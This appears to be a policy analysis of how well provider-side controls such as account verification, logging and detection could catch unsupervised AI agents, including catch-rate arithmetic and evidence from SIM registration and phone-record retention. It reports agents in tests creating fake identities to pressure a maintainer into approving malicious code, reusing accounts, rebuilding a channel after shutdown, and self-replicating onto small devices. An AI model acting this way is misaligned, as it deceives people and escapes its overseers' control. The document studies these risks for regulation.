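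| Opponent | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-capability user | 13 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Medium-capability user | 6 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| High-capability user | 3 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| State that runs its own models | 0 | 3 | 17 | 0 |

The control closest to this scheme is verifying accounts and tracing requests to them. It is adequate for users with few resources, partly adequate for those with more, and inadequate for those with the most.

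The three controls that remain adequate against a high-capability user are counting tokens, counting cached and reasoning tokens separately, and signing tool calls. All three produce accurate records. A foreign intelligence service can't stop a provider from counting its tokens, but the provider can't tell from an exact count under a front company's name whether an agent is unsupervised. The number of controls useful for finding prohibited agents run by such a user is therefore probably closer to zero than to three.

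The numbers count adequate controls, so thirteen out of twenty doesn't mean that providers would catch 65 percent of careless users. Ansari rated the controls from companies' documentation and published research, without attacking any of them. A second rater rechecked seven controls, but only for whether the technology was ready, so nobody has independently checked the ratings in the table. Ansari chose the more pessimistic rating when in doubt, but gave some unfinished controls credit for features that companies don't yet offer. The steep decline in adequate controls from careless users to states is still believable, because a capable opponent can avoid the provider altogether.

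### Five kinds of violator

A careless hobbyist might set an agent to answer messages on a forum and then go on holiday. The account is in the hobbyist's own name, the posting tool is clearly labelled, and an email from the provider would probably end the violation. But the provider may not notice an agent that answers ten messages a day, because its requests have gaps of several hours, much like a person's. The provider would also see nothing if the hobbyist ran a small model on a gaming computer.

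The four traders are a firm cutting corners. The search would probably flag their agent, and the provider would catch them when nobody answered its calls at night. If they paid someone who didn't understand the trades to answer the phone and press pause, the provider would probably clear them.

An employee or former employee would know more. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees revealed 17 percent of them, compared with 7 percent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main regulator. A four-person firm has fewer potential informants, but a tip line would still cost much less than a more elaborate search of the logs.

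A criminal group can get around customer identification by using stolen keys, paying people to stand in for identity checks, or running an open-weight model. The harm it does is most likely to expose it, since victims complain and investigators can trace the money. Reused payment cards and network addresses would then help the provider find the group's other accounts. A group that uses AI only to automate its own bookkeeping would give nobody a reason to investigate.

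Methods that only a skilled group can use today may spread to less skilled users. Goemans and colleagues note that a scaffold "proliferates freely" once people know how to build it, and that people with few resources have already built complicated ones. A user whom Ansari would rate as medium-capability might then evade controls the way a high-capability user can.

A state could buy inference through front companies with genuine documents, and it would then look like any other well-funded customer. If it runs its own models, no provider can observe it. Ansari gives rate limits and signed tool calls partial credit even here, which seems generous, because a state running a published model on its own servers needs neither a provider's quota nor its signature. Customer checks would not find such an agent, though intelligence agencies or treaty inspectors might.

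An AI system could end up without a responsible owner in ordinary ways. If the trading firm went bankrupt and nobody switched off the agent, it would keep trading until the payment card failed. The provider would have the verified names of four people, and would soon discover the problem when its calls went unanswered.

Identifying the customer is harder if the agent controls its own money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce conducted by AI agents, notes that financial identity rules assume a human account holder. If an agent controls a digital wallet and transacts independently, the customer might be the person who deployed it or the company that supplies its model. An autonomy law should settle this by requiring a named person or company behind every account, and the provider should have to close the account if that person or company can't be reached.

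### Whether models can obtain accounts and computing power

An agent that nobody owns would need accounts and somewhere to run. AISI tests models on simplified versions of the necessary tasks, including passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 such tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions at that time.

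Agents have since invented identities without being told to. In the tests that AISI disclosed in August 2026, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake people online to pressure the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI found 19 actions outside the intended scope in 10 of 122 runs. Some agents left accounts that later agents could reuse. The tests had permissive conditions and some misconfigured instructions, so these figures don't indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use. But reused accounts would be a problem for any scheme that assumes one verified person is behind each account.

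Closing the accounts may not be enough either. After OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials and deleted the message board they had used during the Hugging Face attack, the agents built another board by a different method.

The scheme would miss any agent that doesn't need an account with a provider. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got itself or another model running on 8 of 9 kinds of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process.

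These tests were simplified too, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think the number of copies of such a system might take days to double. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month. No provider could shut them down, so device makers and internet companies would have to deal with them.

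### Multiplying the chances

A provider can stop a violation only if several things all go right. The percentages here are invented for illustration. Sixty percent of violations take place on providers that the law covers. Of those, 70 percent are in accounts where the provider can see the agent's own requests, rather than behind a wrapper, a reseller or a stolen key. The provider detects 80 percent of the visible ones and acts on 90 percent of those it detects:

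0.60 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 0.30

The scheme therefore catches 30 percent of violations, although the provider's search finds four out of five of the agents it can see.

| Change | Covered | Visible | Detected | Acted on | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Better detection | 60% | 70% | 95% | 90% | 36% |
| Wider coverage | 80% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 40% |
| Both | 80% | 70% | 95% | 90% | 48% |
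| Perfect detection and action | 60% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 42% |

Wider coverage helps more than better detection because coverage starts lower and so has more room to grow. Even with flawless searches and action in every case, the scheme would catch only 42 percent if nothing else changed.

Extending coverage helps less if the new companies are bad at detecting agents. Suppose the extra 20 percent of violations are on small hosts that detect only 40 percent of the agents they can see. The scheme would then catch 35 percent of violations in total instead of 40, slightly less than with better detection alone. A law that covers small hosts should therefore provide them with search software and some help using it.

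The average catch rate also doesn't show which violators are caught. Among 1,000 violators, the scheme might catch 280 of 700 careless ones and 20 of 300 determined ones, or 30 percent overall. If each determined violator does ten times as much harm as a careless one, the violators caught account for only 13 percent of the harm.

A regulator could replace some of these guesses with measurements. It could plant agents to find the detection rate and audit providers to find how often they act. Coverage is the hardest to measure because it requires evidence of violations on machines that no provider monitors. For that, the regulator would have to rely on reports from victims, exchanges and other outside services.

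### Evidence from SIM cards and phone records

Many countries already require people to identify themselves when they buy a SIM card, usually to reduce crime. Mexico introduced such a rule in 2009 and repealed it three years later. Its Senate cited a 40 percent rise in daily extortion calls and an 8 percent rise in kidnappings between 2009 and 2010, and observed that criminals don't use phones registered in their own names. These figures can't show that registration failed, because Mexico's drug war was also getting worse and crime might have risen even faster without the rule.

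The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, reported in 2016 that it knew of no empirical evidence that SIM card registration directly reduces crime. Its members pay for registration, so it has a reason to be skeptical, but governments that favor these rules have published little to contradict it.

The Philippines made SIM registration compulsory at the end of 2022, but text-message scams continued. Investigators from the country's National Bureau of Investigation then tried registering cards themselves. In September 2023 they told senators that the system had accepted a photograph of a monkey as the customer's face. Their test exposed a weakness that could not be seen from the number of registered cards. A regulator could run similar planted tests on AI providers.

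The evidence on compulsory retention of phone and internet records is somewhat better. Germany's Constitutional Court struck down the country's retention law in March 2010, which let researchers compare the periods before and after. The Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Criminal Law found no sign that losing the records had lowered the share of recorded crimes that police solved. Switzerland, which had for about a decade required records to be kept for six months, did not solve systematically more crimes than Germany. The institute also interviewed investigators and prosecutors, and investigators described individual cases in which they missed having the data.

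The study covered less than a year without the law, and national crime statistics don't show which cases depended on phone records, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit, or a large one for a rare crime. But it is reasonable evidence against a big effect on crime in general.

Supporters of data retention often cite how much police use the records. In 2011 the European Commission reported more than 2 million requests a year across the EU. Like a count of closed accounts, that figure measures activity rather than results, and police might have solved many of the same cases without the records.

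An American program was more like a search of AI logs, because analysts used it to look for suspicious connections in nearly everyone's phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the program in 2014 and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A narrower successor cost about $100 million over four years and twice produced information that the FBI did not already have.

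Unattended trading agents would be much more common than terrorist plots, and an AI provider can directly stop an agent, while a phone company can't stop a kidnapper. The scheme could therefore do better than these programs. Still, they give a legislature little reason to expect a large effect from identity checks and stored records alone.

### Deterrence

All these counts leave out people who obey the rule because they might get caught. Suppose 1,000 firms would run unsupervised agents under a law that nobody feared, and the scheme catches 30 percent of them. It closes 300 accounts and leaves 700 agents running. If the threat of a check persuades 400 of the firms to hire night supervisors, the same catch rate closes only 180 accounts and leaves 420 agents running. The scheme works much better even though it closes 40 percent fewer accounts.

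The traders might reason about it in terms of money. If a night supervisor costs $60,000 a year and they have a 30 percent chance of getting caught in that year, a fine deters them once it exceeds:

$60,000 ÷ 0.30 = $200,000

If a four-person firm could cut its chance of being caught to 1 percent by renting a machine and running a small model, the fine would have to exceed $6 million to deter it, and the firm probably couldn't pay that. Larger fines therefore can't make up for poor coverage. In a 2013 review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin likewise concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more reliably than the severity of punishment.

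A Danish tax experiment suggests that deterrence would work where enforcement relies on self-reporting. Henrik Kleven and colleagues (2011) worked with the tax authority, which audited a randomly chosen half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. The audits found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks had already reported, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit, also sent at random, made people declare more self-reported income.

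A provider's record of an agent's running time resembles a bank's report of a taxpayer's income, since the customer can't easily alter it. A customer's claim to have a night supervisor resembles income that only the taxpayer reports, so the threat of a phone call could noticeably reduce false claims. The threat would probably do little to deter a criminal group using someone else's account.

A regulator could measure the effect much as the Danish study did. It would randomly pick half of the registered agents that run overnight and send their owners a letter warning them to expect more calls. A few months later it would call both halves. If someone could pause the agent in 70 percent of the warned group and 60 percent of the other, the letter would have raised supervision by 10 percentage points. The regulator should also compare how many owners in each group closed their accounts, because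 some may have responded to the letter by moving their agents to rented machines.
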